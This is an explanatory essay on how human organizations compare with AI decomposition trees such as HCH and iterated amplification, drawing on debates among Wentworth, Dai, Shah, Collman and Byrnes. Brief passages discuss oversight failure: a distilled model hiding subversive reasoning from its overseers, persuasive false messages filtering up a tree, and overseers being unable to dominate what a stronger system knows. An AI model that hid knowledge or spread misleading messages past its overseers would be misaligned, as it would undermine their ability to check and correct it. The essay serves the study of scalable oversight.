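# How human organizations differ from AI decomposition trees, and which organizational lessons carry over

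## Amplification trees and how their workers differ from employees

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting the thinking into small, self-contained pieces and giving each piece to a worker who does not see the whole. The worker can be a person or a model call, which is one run of a language model on one input. A worker who finds a piece too hard can split it again, so the work forms a tree. Questions go down the branches, answers come back up, and someone at the top combines them into one reply. Ought, a non-profit research organization that ran the Factored Cognition project, described the workers as agents "who don't know the big picture".

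Most of the interest in such trees comes from AI safety. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly for behavior that people cannot efficiently judge. A person who cannot check a long analysis may still be able to check each small step, if someone can divide the analysis that finely. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) started from the related problem that many real tasks have goals that are complex or hard to specify, and that training a system on an easier substitute for the goal can go wrong.

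Firms, government departments and scientific communities also divide hard problems among people who each see a part, and both supporters and critics of decomposition trees cite these groups as evidence. The more closely an employee resembles a model call, the more we can learn about trees from how firms perform.

### Fifteen minutes per worker

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* assumes a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task. At 250 words a minute, H could read fewer than 4,000 words in that time and would have no time left to think. This limit on how much text or time a worker has for its subtask is called "bounded context". Any larger task requires combining many such workers.

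Write x for the task, n for the number of calls to H that the budget allows, and f(x, n) for the answer that comes out. With one worker, f(x, n) = H(x), and the method solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. A chain of three workers does better:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. The first worker receives the task, the number 2 (calls still to come) and an empty note, and writes down some progress. The second receives the task, the number 1 and the note, and improves the note. The third finishes the job. Only the note passes from one worker to the next, and it has to be short enough to read with time left over. Workers in such a chain are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next unless someone writes it down and supplies it again.

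In the other arrangement, recursion, each worker may ask further workers subquestions, and they may do the same, up to a shared limit of n calls. With no limit, the result is HCH.

### HCH

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an ideal that nobody could build. In a post of that name, first published in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) defined it using a man called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment".

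Readers of the post immediately asked where the recursion stops. If every Hugh forwards the question unchanged, the recursion never ends and no one does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, described a policy that does terminate, in which Hugh answers what he can, splits what he can't, and puts each part to the machine separately. To prove a conjecture, he might decide that three lemmas would be enough and ask for a proof of each. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas, and so on until a copy receives one that is easy enough to prove directly. A copy who gets stuck can report that upward. Christiano accepted that if the questions never reach such a stopping point, the definition fits a whole class of systems rather than a single one.

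How much each worker can do depends on which human is copied and how long each copy may think. Time spent waiting for answers from below doesn't count toward a copy's limit, since otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the top worker's limit. One commenter proposed a finite tree with ten levels, in which each worker can ask up to ten questions and think for up to a day. A full tree would have about 1.1 billion workers and use some three million years of human thought, though no worker would think for longer than a day. Christiano guessed that it could start without calculus and work out general relativity, at least if workers could also pass around references to material they had not read. He added that most people were less optimistic.

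### One question, split twice

A smaller, invented example shows how isolated the workers are. Suppose a town wants to know whether to replace an old steel bridge, and has an inspection report, a traffic count and a budget. The top worker asks three subquestions (A, B and C), and two of the workers answering them ask subquestions of their own.

| Worker | Text the worker receives | Answer returned | What the worker never learns |
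|---|---|---|---|
| Top | "Should our town replace the Mill Street bridge or repair it?" Attached: inspection report, traffic count, budget | "Repair it." | How the workers below arrived at their answers |
| A | "For how many years would this bridge carry normal traffic after repairs?" Attached: inspection report | "About 15." | That the town is weighing up a new bridge |
| A1 | "Which parts of the bridge does this report list as corroded, and how badly?" Attached: inspection report | "The main girders, which have lost a tenth of their thickness." | Why anyone wants to know |
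| A2 | "How long does a repaired steel girder last if rust has taken a tenth of its thickness?" | "About 15 years." | That the girder belongs to a bridge |
| B | "Over 30 years, which costs less: repairing this bridge or replacing it?" Attached: inspection report, budget | "Repairing it." | That worker A expects a repair to last 15 years |
| C | "How much trouble would closing this bridge for a year cause?" Attached: traffic count | "A moderate amount. 4,000 vehicles a day would need another route." | What else the traffic sheet contains, having passed it on unread |
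| C1 | "How many vehicles a day does this sheet record?" Attached: traffic count | "4,000." | That the question is about a closure |

Suppose that worker B assumed one repair would last the full 30 years but didn't say so in its answer. Worker A's figure contradicts this assumption, but A and B cannot see each other's work, and the top worker sees only the words "repairing it". Suppose also that a footnote on the traffic sheet mentions an ambulance station on the far bank. Worker C1 read the footnote but returned only a number, because that was all it was asked for.

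The plain tree has remedies for both. The top worker could ask B to list every assumption, and C could ask C1 to report anything on the sheet about who uses the bridge. But each remedy works only if the asker thinks of it beforehand. Ought anticipated failures of this type, in which every step looks right locally and no one can notice that the whole has gone wrong. It proposed a command that turns the entire tree, including the questions above a worker's own, into data the worker can inspect. It also doubted how much this would help, because reasoning about a large tree while seeing only a small part at a time may be hard for the same reasons that made the original problem hard.

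Isolation also leads workers to duplicate work. Worker B might well have asked someone how long a repaired girder lasts, without knowing that A2 had already answered. Vaniver pointed out that a big tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. Ought's partial fix is a cache that stores every answer and reuses it when the same question comes up again.

Readers of the table can easily underestimate all this because they see every row at once, which no worker does. Ought had the same concern about its early trials, in which one person did the whole breakdown, and it planned trials with about five people to find out how much harder the work becomes when workers are actually isolated.

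### What strong HCH adds

In plain HCH a worker exists for one question, but in strong HCH the asker can return to the same worker. In Ought's account, the worker can still see the first exchange when it reads a follow-up. The asker can also include a reference to that worker in a message to someone else. Worker C, for example, could go back to C1 and ask whether the traffic sheet mentioned anything besides the count, or could pass a reference to C1 up so that the top worker could ask.

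Ought treats workers like saved versions of a document, so a worker's earlier state remains available, unlike an employee's. Sending a message to version 1 returns a reply and a reference to version 2, which includes the exchange. Version 1 doesn't change, and anyone with a reference to it can start again from there.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary of his views, describes strong HCH differently, with workers who talk to each other directly and can all read and write a shared external memory. This difference matters for a comparison with firms. Ought preferred records that no one can alter because they keep each worker's duty simple (return whatever most helps the worker who asked). The duty becomes less clear when a change in one branch can affect work in a distant one. Zhu needed the shared memory for tasks that require workers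 to build up knowledge, such as designing a rocket when no single worker starts out knowing calculus.

Zhu calls the plain version "weak HCH" and reports that most people used "HCH" to mean this version, while Christiano had come to use it for the strong one. People who disagree about whether HCH workers remember anything may be thinking of different trees.

### From copies of Hugh to copies of a model

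Iterated amplification is a training method meant to approximate this ideal with machines. It begins with a weak model that its overseers have reason to trust. In the amplification step, a person splits a task among many copies of the model and combines their answers. The team is slow and expensive, but it can do more than one copy can. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model to directly give the kind of answers the team produced, so some of what the team worked out ends up in the new model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The new model then replaces the old one in the team, and the cycle repeats.

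Zhu describes a cycle in which each new model is stronger than its predecessor but weaker than the team that trained it. The method relies on that gap because the team has to question the new model about its reasons, at random and in great depth, and penalize it heavily for anything subversive. Zhu warns that people often describe the method without these checks, which are supposed to provide most of the safety.

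Zhu also points out that a distilled model is an ordinary trained model and need not reason internally like a tree of consultants. The system resembles an office of workers passing questions to one another only during amplification. The comparison with employees therefore applies only to that step, where each model call corresponds to an employee.

### Employees and model calls side by side

The table's standard case is the plain tree, which has no follow-up messages or shared memory. The first six rows list what employees have that calls in such a tree lack or have much less of. The last four list what the calls have that employees lack or have much less of.

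| | Employee in an organization | Model call in a plain tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees have more** | | |
| Long-term memory | Remembers earlier projects, clients and colleagues | Has only the text supplied with the subtask |
| Shared culture | Absorbs how things are done here, mostly without instruction | Shares its training with every other call, but no customs of this project unless someone writes them down |
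| Tacit knowledge | Has a feel for this plant or this client that no manual contains | Has know-how from training, none of it from this job |
| Side conversations | Can ask someone in another department | Exchanges text only with the worker above and the workers below |
| Power to question the task | Can push back, go to someone more senior, or refuse | Can return an objection in place of an answer, which only the asker receives |
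| Learning on the job | Gets better with each month of work | Has the same weights on the thousandth call as on the first |
| **Model calls have more** | | |
| Identical weights | Differs from every colleague in skill and temperament | Is the same worker in every position |
| Near-free copying | Takes months to recruit and train | Costs only the computing time of another run |
| Broad pretrained knowledge | Knows one or two fields well | Can draw on law, metallurgy and accounting within one subtask |
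| No career interests | Has a salary, a reputation and a next promotion to think about | Has none of these, though training may instill other unwanted aims |

Some rows in the table are less clear-cut than they look. Vaniver's Hugh could report that he had made no progress, so even the simplest tree allows escalation, meaning that a worker passes a problem back to whoever set it. But the complaint goes to only one reader, who may have written the bad question. Because the workers have identical weights, there is no need to match them to jobs, but there is also no colleague who would have read the question differently.

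Of these differences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of Christiano's proposal, emphasized learning on the job most. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he framed his objection around copies of a starting agent that run for at most one cumulative day. That is nearly a hundred times Ought's allowance, but far less than the working time an employee has accumulated after a year.

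### How current systems depart from the 2016 picture

These limits were assumptions of a thought experiment, and developers have since relaxed several of them. A commercial model can now process a whole book in one call, whereas Ought's worker had time for a few pages. Agents built on such models run for many steps in a session and can search the web, run programs and save files for later sessions.

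AI agents still run into length limits. In *Florian Dietz's Shortform*, Dietz describes working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When a session reaches its context limit, Claude Code "compacts" the conversation, replacing it with a summary that loses detail. Dietz therefore kept structured memory that would survive compaction. The summary serves the same purpose as the note that one fifteen-minute worker leaves for the next in Ought's taxonomy. A memory file resembles what Ought called a persistent workspace, a page that stays open after the first answer so that later workers can keep improving it.

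Tools can let workers in a tree affect one another, which longer inputs do not. Ought was willing to let every worker look things up in Wikipedia, which hardly changes while a problem is being solved. It objected to giving them all direct access to a computer that keeps its state, because one worker's actions would interfere with another's. Coding agents that share a folder can interfere with each other in this way. When one agent edits a file and another later reads it, information moves between two branches without passing through the worker who set both tasks, much as it does when two employees talk without their manager.

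Dietz also had to choose how much each worker should know when judging a large number of model responses. A script could have sent hundreds of separate calls, each with a short prompt, which is close to the plain tree. Dietz instead used sub-agents, full sessions that first read the design of the experiment, including what would count as a detection, and then judged 50 responses each. This was slower and cost more. The same kind of model can work either way, so "stateless" describes how someone has set up the work, not a fixed property of the worker. However, a long session or a memory file doesn't change the model's weights. The agent holds whatever it learns on the job as text, and the next session starts without that text unless a person or program supplies it again.

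## Arguments over whether human institutions show that decomposition can work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who has worked at several startups, argued in a 2022 post that anyone who has worked at a company already has evidence against decomposition trees. He called the post an uncharitable rant and warned that it gave his raw intuitions and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. HCH looked to him like an infinite bureaucracy, and he asked why anyone would expect one to work.

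Without the sarcasm, his argument has four premises:

1. Companies split cognitive work badly, even when most of their staff mean well.
2. They do so because good interfaces are scarce and coordination is hard.
3. The workers in a tree are people or imitations of people, so they would be no better at finding interfaces.
4. Making AI safe through decomposition requires splitting nearly every subproblem that comes up, and a single failure could spoil the result.

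He concludes that a tree would fail at a problem as hard as AI alignment, and for the same reasons that companies struggle.

An interface is the agreed boundary between two pieces of work, which specifies what each side hands over and what it may assume. In an earlier post, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, Wentworth explained why he thinks good interfaces are rare. His first example is a refrigerator that belonged to the design writer Don Norman. It had a temperature control for each of its two compartments, but turning either control changed the temperature in both, so the controls implied a division that didn't match how the machine worked. Wentworth thinks organizations often make the same mistake when they divide work between departments. He adds that anyone who could reliably find good divisions would make a lot of money, so people have probably looked for a general method without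 finding one.

One reader of that post asked what *isn't* an interface, since the word seemed to cover programming languages, iron bars and janitors. The complaint is fair, because if the term is that broad, people can blame almost any failure at work on a bad interface after the fact, and the claim that interfaces are scarce becomes hard to test.

### What companies have managed to split

Wentworth accepts that some work splits well, with assembly lines as his standard example, along with competitive markets in interchangeable products. He would also be more optimistic about splitting up mathematics than anything involving the physical world. But he doubts that problems in general split well. If a project had 200 subproblems and each had an independent 99% chance of splitting cleanly, there would be only about a 13% chance that all 200 would split cleanly.

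A decomposition tree fails only on subproblems that can't be split and are too big for one worker to do whole. Wentworth's fourth premise is therefore a much stronger objection when each worker has fifteen minutes than when each can read a whole book and work for hours.

A commenter with the opposite intuition pointed to companies that had gone through Y Combinator, a startup investor. Their value when sold or listed rose roughly in line with their number of employees, and almost all of those worth over $100 million had more than 100 staff. The commenter asked why companies would keep hiring if splitting work failed as badly as Wentworth claimed. Wentworth replied that a high valuation tends to cause hiring rather than the other way round, and that Instagram had, as he remembered it, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that 100 people can do more in a month than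 one person because they put in 100 times the hours, but he wanted to know whether they can do so without any one of them handling a large part of the problem.

That reply seems right to me, but it also weakens his own evidence. An employee at a large firm typically spends months or years on one part of the work, so we can't learn much from the firm's success or dysfunction about what happens when each worker gets fifteen minutes. Another commenter, who had mostly worked on programming projects, guessed that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people work about ten times as fast as one. If so, splitting work is wasteful but still worthwhile for anyone who can get labor cheaply.

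The evidence from big companies also suffers from selection bias. As the Y Combinator commenter observed, big companies almost by definition work on problems that someone has managed to divide, or they wouldn't have hired so many people. Problems that resist division may stay with individuals and small teams, where nobody counts them as failures of decomposition.

### The lawyer and the business owner

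Wentworth's most concrete example is a contract produced by a business owner, who knows roughly what she wants but little about law, and her lawyer, who knows the law but not what she wants. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to produce a much better contract. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could write code and those who couldn't, and between mortgage customers who understood mortgages and those who didn't.

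Wentworth aimed the example at "sandwiching", a type of experiment that AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. A person with a problem but no expertise works with a model that has the expertise, and they try to match a human expert. Cotra thought the outcome was uncertain, but Wentworth thought centuries of dealings between lawyers and clients had already settled the question, because people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem and still have no general solution.

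The example does isolate an information problem, since an honest, hard-working lawyer may still not know which clause will matter to the client in three years. But Wentworth compares lawyer and client with an ideal person who has both kinds of knowledge, and they can fall short of that ideal and still do far better than the client would alone. Clients also pay lawyers by the hour, which discourages the long questioning that might close some of the gap. One commenter objected that sandwiching is a way to measure *any* method for getting good results from a model, and isn't really a test of decomposition. On this view, it works by holding back the correct answers and checking against them at the end.

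### Selfish workers or missing information?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, replied that Wentworth had applied his intuitions about institutions to HCH without showing that they hold there. Dai named two differences. People in a firm have different interests, even if most consciously try to help. People are also expensive, so firms have to economize on them, whereas HCH could include any number of coordinators.

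Dai's first point came from the economic theory of the firm. Economists try to explain why large hierarchical companies exist when everyone could instead work as an independent contractor. Their models depend on the participants wanting different things. If everyone wanted the same thing, most "transaction costs" (the costs of bargaining, checking up on people and enforcing deals) would disappear. Copies of one person who share a goal might then avoid most of what goes wrong in a company.

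Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same literature. He thought a major difficulty was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as a matter of rewarding the right people, but even a group whose members all share one goal has to know whose work to rely on and where more effort would help. Prices similarly provide both incentives and information. A high price for steel encourages mills to produce more, and a builder who has never seen a mill can learn from it that steel is scarce.

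Another participant gave the example of his group house, which had spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. The housemates then replaced the rules with a charge of $1 per "microcovid", a small unit of infection risk. Each person did as they liked, added up the risk and paid the house. The charge saved a great deal of negotiation, even though the housemates already trusted each other to be honest.

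This shows that honest people still need something like a price. It doesn't quite show that people with a shared goal do, because the housemates wanted different things. One might care about seeing friends and another about takeaway food. Copies of one worker who all want the same correct answer are a clearer case of a shared goal, but they still need some way to divide a limited supply of calls. If a tree has 1,000 calls and the workers on two branches each request 800, someone has to judge which branch will use them better, and neither worker can see the other's problem.

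Dai agreed that a price can carry hidden information, but replied that when interests differ, each side also has a reason to distort the price, which prevents some trades that would benefit both. He thought the cost of gathering information matters less if labor is free and unlimited. Dai was also skeptical of HCH, for this and other reasons, but he wanted Wentworth to explain why shared goals and free labor together would still not be enough.

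Wentworth answered by pointing to organizations where people mostly share goals. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone tried to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people hide evidence against their own answers partly by reflex, and that imitations of people would have the same reflex. As for free labor, he noted that most institutions don't spend the largest part of their budget on coordinators. If adding coordinators kept helping, he would expect firms to hire more until coordinators were their largest expense. But he acknowledged that this argument may be weakened by managers who avoid hiring coordinators who would compete with them for influence.

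I think the startups are Wentworth's best evidence here, because they come closest to removing selfishness while leaving everything else in place. But the evidence is one person's recollections, and the staff were different people with different knowledge. The bridge example from the previous section is a simpler case of failure without selfishness. Worker B wasn't selfish, but its unstated assumption that one repair would last 30 years spoiled the town's answer. Free labor would have caught the mistake only if someone had used some of it to compare assumptions across branches. Dai is right that much of what we dislike about bureaucracies may come from conflicting interests, but removing the conflict would not prevent this kind of failure.

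### Shah's three differences

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, was also more hopeful than Wentworth and gave three reasons why a tree of model calls differs from a bureaucracy.

Wentworth first argued that people in typical bureaucracies don't seem aligned with the goals the bureaucracy is meant to pursue, and he asked why imitations of people would be any different. Shah replied that he had in mind a model trained on demonstrations of the task, or on people's judgments of its work, rather than a simulated office worker with a full set of human desires. He hoped such a model would just try to do the task, but he admitted that producing it might be the hard part. He also thought that identical workers would have less to fight about, even if they had human desires.

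Much of this disagreement arises because Wentworth and Shah imagine different workers. Wentworth's objection applies to HCH as originally defined, whose workers would share even Hugh's reluctance to admit mistakes. It applies less to a model trained for a narrow task. Such a model isn't guaranteed to have good motives either, so Shah's reply moves the problem from the organization to the training.

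The second difference concerns protocols, the rules workers follow when they split tasks, report doubts and combine answers. Suppose a good protocol takes 40 hours to learn. A firm with 1,000 employees needs 40,000 hours to teach it to everyone, and another 40 for each new hire. With copies of one model, developers do this work only once, however many copies they run. In the same 40,000 hours, they could develop a protocol a thousand times as elaborate.

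Wentworth accepted this point. He added that if it was the main reason for trees to outperform existing institutions, it should be more central to the proposals, and that testing it on people should be a high priority. Shah had in mind a specific test, a relay run by Ought in which people took short turns at a programming puzzle. The results were poor, but Shah suspected that the players would have done much better if they had agreed on a protocol first.

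The advantage is real, but every worker in the tree has to use some of its bounded context to read the protocol, even though the protocol is developed only once. At 250 words a minute, a worker would need four minutes to read a 1,000-word protocol, which is more than a quarter of a fifteen-minute allowance. Developers can avoid this by training the protocol into the model's weights, which a firm can't do with its new employees.

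Shah's third difference was size. After one round of amplification and distillation in which each worker can ask two subquestions, the new model imitates a worker with two helpers. After two rounds, each helper has two helpers of its own. The bottom row of the imagined tree doubles every round, so after 100 rounds it contains

2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30

workers, or about 150 billion billion for every person alive. Nobody has to run that many calls. Each training example needs only one worker at the top and two calls to the latest model, so 100 rounds cost roughly 100 times as much as one round. Shah conceded that the result would probably be a poor approximation of such a tree. As an illustration, if each round kept 99% of what mattered from the round before, only 37% would be left after 100 rounds.

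Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He allowed that everything might change at some enormous size, but one could say that about anything, and he wanted a reason to expect a change for the better. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group of fifteen-minute workers already does at least slightly better than one such worker, and a medium group slightly better than a small one. He was confident that small teams of real people outperform individuals, but thought the rest of his argument would have to depend on the other differences he had named.

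I don't think size is a separate argument after that concession. A hundred layers could improve the answer enormously if each improves it a little, but they will obscure it if each adds a little confusion. Wentworth's evidence is also limited here because no human organization is anywhere near the sizes in question.

Shah later added a fourth difference, which is that governments and the public impose awkward rules on large organizations that small teams can ignore. A tree would presumably escape these rules. Another commenter wondered whether safety measures, such as requiring every worker to keep its reasoning transparent, might be rules of this kind. Shah was unsure whether a transparency rule would do similar harm. He mostly rejected the separate worry that developers would give the model bad feedback on its reasoning, because he expected them to give that feedback far more attention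 than outsiders give the rules they impose on bureaucracies.

### How a persuasive message climbs the tree

Wentworth also argued that a large tree can go wrong even if every worker in it is doing their best. For example, a worker near the bottom might ignore their subtask and instead tell the worker above that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and give an argument. The worker above finds this compelling and passes it on. Workers at each level have limited attention for such messages, so the messages that reach the top are those that workers found hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true.

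A small calculation shows how strong this filter could be. Take the tree from the previous section, with ten levels and ten questions per worker. Its bottom row has a billion workers, and a message from there has to pass eight readers before it reaches the top worker. Suppose one bottom worker in a million sends a stray message, which makes 1,000 messages, of which ten are gripping and 990 are dull. Each reader passes on a gripping message with a probability of 90% and a dull one with a probability of 10%. On average, about four of the gripping messages reach the top worker. The chance that even one dull message does is about one in 100,000.

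These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on what makes a message gripping. If readers are good at telling true from false, the same filter will favor true messages. The filter becomes dangerous when readers can't check a claim and have to judge it by how it sounds. Identical workers could make this worse, since a message that fools one may well fool the next.

Restricting what workers may return can prevent false alarms, but it also blocks true ones. In the bridge example, worker C1 could send back only a count of vehicles, so it could not have raised a false alarm. It also could not mention the ambulance station, and that omission was one of the tree's failures. Any format that let C1 add a footnote about the station would also let it send an urgent false claim.

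One commenter asked about a version of HCH whose workers could run laboratory experiments on many of the subquestions. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about that version, since an experiment can show that a claim is false however persuasive it is. He also thought that copies of himself would watch for messages that spread too easily. But he distrusted this thought, because most people probably believe that a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and most of them are probably wrong.

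Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but he knew of no strong real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams not worth having. His position seems reasonable, since the mechanism is plausible but nobody in the exchange had measured how strong it is.

### When the top question is wrong

In a separate exchange with Wentworth about mistakes at the top, Joe Collman, who also works on AI alignment, suggested that HCH would avoid much of the friction in bureaucracies because its workers share the same unselfish values. He added that with strong HCH, the workers could adopt any organizational form they liked. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies built for a similar purpose already exist. Government intelligence services, for example, exist to help the person at the top make decisions, and in his experience such organizations were no less dysfunctional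 than others.

Wentworth's deeper objection was that some mental work can't be delegated. Suppose the person at the top can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud. She could ask someone else to judge, but then she has to know who is a good judge of experts, and asking a third person repeats the problem. Similarly, if the top question doesn't convey what she wants, nobody further down has anything better to work from. He considered this a limit on what HCH can do, however much labor it has.

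Collman answered that a sensible top worker would pass a hard question unchanged to something like a scientific community, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another, rather than split it straight away. Such a tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Each worker could also use a "parent pointer", a reference to the worker who asked the question, to look up the context or ask what an ambiguous phrase meant.

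Wentworth was unconvinced, because a question written in English is already a stand-in for what the person asking it has in mind. He said that a boss at a software company can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it, and the staff will still often build the wrong thing.

If the top worker writes a clear question and a worker three levels down receives a garbled version, parent pointers can fix that by letting the lower worker read the original. But if the top worker left out something that mattered to her, the pointers lead only to the same incomplete text. Escalation can still help if a worker notices the gap. For example, a worker might ask whether the town cares about emergency access, and someone at the top could then answer. Escalation can't help if the question seems complete, because workers then have no reason to ask.

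Unlike Wentworth's software staff, a copy of Hugh has all of Hugh's background, so it may guess what he meant when a colleague would not. But Shah, the optimist, had remarked before the relay that explaining a solution is hard "even between two copies of me" when only one of them knows the answer. The advantage of shared background also applies only to HCH as an ideal, because a language model answering a town official's question isn't a copy of the official.

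Wentworth and Collman also disagreed about who would notice what the tree had missed. Wentworth complained that whenever a critic named a problem with HCH, someone answered that the humans inside could just do something to avoid it. He thought these answers implied a giant unstated list of things the humans had to get right, and he wanted the list in advance. Running the tree wouldn't produce it, he argued, because you can't see that a tree is missing the right questions unless you already know what they are. Collman replied that the plan included humans because of this list, and that they would hardly be necessary if anyone could write it out in full. He was assuming a hand-picked team with good tools in place of a single Hugh. He wasn't sure whether such a team would miss a necessary precaution, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer rather than admit its limits.

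Neither of them showed which kind of failure is more likely. But Collman became less sure of his case when he turned from HCH to iterated amplification, because it isn't practical for a real training process to run whole communities of critics for every question.

### Ten engineers who have to keep talking

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained as a physicist, based a similar doubt on his experience of engineering teams. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could, but in his experience they do this by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the whole job overlap heavily. He argues that the project would collapse if 100 people, each spending a tenth of the time, replaced them.

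Byrnes's reason is that abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets one person use another's work without knowing the details, and it leaks when the details turn out to matter anyway. On a single project at his last job, Byrnes might sketch the algorithms, read the specification sheets for the lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person for each task, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared once someone realized that the users' requirements weren't quite what the team had thought.

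Byrnes goes beyond a general complaint about bureaucracy by identifying what an isolated worker can't do. A worker asked to "find a laser that meets this specification" can search well and report honestly that none exists. The useful answer, "change the algorithm and you won't need one", requires knowledge from another branch. The worker who set both subtasks could find that answer, but only by understanding lasers and algorithms well enough to see the connection, and then one worker would again be doing much of the thinking.

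In another discussion, Byrnes compared factored cognition to a meeting where you present your report and then leave. If someone later proposes an idea that you tried last week, you aren't there to say that it failed. Strong HCH lets the others call you back, but they have to suspect that you know something relevant. In a real meeting, you would speak up without being asked. The writer Byrnes was replying to agreed that this was a problem but not that it was unsolvable, and Byrnes said only that he was cautiously pessimistic.

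His account covers design work with many interacting parts, but not how common such work is. He also assumes human limits on reading. A single model call that can read the specification sheets, the algorithms and the users' requirements together might do what Byrnes did, but it would do so without decomposing the problem.

### Ramanujan and the street of houses

The last objection is about insight. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu, who also wrote the FAQ on Christiano's agenda, considers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for solving problems in sudden flashes that he could not explain. In one anecdote, Ramanujan was asked about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The problem was to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan replied at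 once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he had known what kind of answer it would be as soon as he heard the question.

The mathematics shows which part of this a tree could reproduce. The two sums are equal exactly when

x² = n(n + 1)/2

A tree can solve this puzzle without needing insight from any worker. It gives each of the 451 possible values of n to a different worker and asks whether the right-hand side is a perfect square. The worker with n = 288 will find that it gives 41,616, which is 204². Another can check that the house numbers on each side of 204 add up to 20,706.

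Ramanujan's general solution takes one more idea. Multiplying the equation by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

so the fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to the square root of 2. For this street it is 577/408. The standard continued fraction for √2 produces that value and, at every second step, another solution. Workers could verify each line of this derivation separately. What the tree lacks is an obvious subquestion whose answer is "think of √2".

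So the anecdote shows only that trees may solve such problems in a completely different way, not that they can't solve them. Brute force works here because there are just 451 cases. Without such a short list, a tree might need an astronomical number of calls to make up for lacking one good guess.

Zhu's title refers to a stricter demand. Christiano wanted HCH to "epistemically dominate" other computations, which roughly means that it should have all the knowledge they have, so that a system it oversees can't hide anything from it. He assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of N, it could dominate that computation with a budget of k times N, for some small constant k. One critic doubted that a constant factor would be enough. Suppose the computation is a theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. HCH might have to work out how the prover reasons and why it succeeds,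 and the computation needed for that could grow much faster than the computation needed to run the prover.

In a reply under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, another reader argued that Ramanujan probably didn't think so differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so a machine that can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate him too. That would answer the worry about ability, since a worker in the tree could then have the insight itself. But the overseer still wouldn't know where the insight came from, and the work was split up in large part so that the overseer could follow the reasoning.

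### How far the comparison with companies can go

Wentworth defended his use of companies as evidence by arguing that the existing world contains far more evidence than any experiment could produce, and that most of it is free. He argued that any research method that ignores this evidence will be slower by orders of magnitude. One critic countered that his evidence came almost entirely from people and their institutions, and that comparing AI systems with computer programs or insects would make it easier to see where the human comparison fails.

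An argument from companies to AI decomposition depends on correctly identifying why companies fail. If they fail because their employees compete for promotion, we can infer little about AI workers, which have no careers. We can infer much more if companies fail because nobody can tell in advance which facts another department will need. Studying ordinary companies can't settle which cause is responsible, because conflicting interests, expensive labor and missing information all occur together in them.

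Examples from companies can still refute sweeping claims. Assembly lines show that some work can be split very finely, and one well-meaning team that builds the wrong product shows that good intentions aren't always enough. They can also suggest mechanisms to look for in a tree, such as Byrnes's leaking abstractions. But they don't show how often those mechanisms would make a tree fail if its workers followed a protocol that no firm could afford to teach.

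Wentworth and Shah both expected the relay to go badly, so its failure gave neither of them much reason to change their mind. Shah had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. A more informative experiment would change one thing at a time. One version could test Shah's explanation by giving the players a carefully designed protocol, and another could test Dai's by paying every player only for the group's success and then adding as many extra players as they wanted.

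## Theory and measurements on teams of identical copies

Shah expected identical workers to have fewer reasons for conflict than a company's employees. The same message may also mislead all of them. Copies share the original's errors as well as its knowledge, so the value of a large team depends on how often its members are wrong about the same things.

### What copies can hand to one another

A manager who delegates a task has to explain it, and even an hour's briefing can't give a subordinate her memory of the last ten meetings. A program can give a copy of a model the original's entire context by starting a second session from everything the first has read and written so far, which engineers call forking.

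Suppose the top worker in the bridge example forked itself to create workers A and B. Both would have the inspection report, the traffic count and the budget, and both would know that the town was choosing between repair and replacement. But B still wouldn't see A's estimate that a repair lasts 15 years unless A reported it, because forks share only the history from before they split. That history also takes up part of each fork's bounded context, and each fork sees the whole problem, which factored cognition was meant to avoid.

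Forking can take little computation because a copy can reuse the original's processing of the text. At each layer of the network, a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses these lists when it processes later tokens, and programs store them in a "KV cache" to avoid computing them again. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), an agent that receives another agent's cache can resume as if it had processed the same context itself.

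Researchers have used this to let agents exchange internal state instead of messages. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes joining one agent's cache to the cache of another agent's instructions and renumbering the positions so that the model treats them as one continuous text. The experiments used only agents running the same model, to ensure that one agent's cache was valid input for the other.

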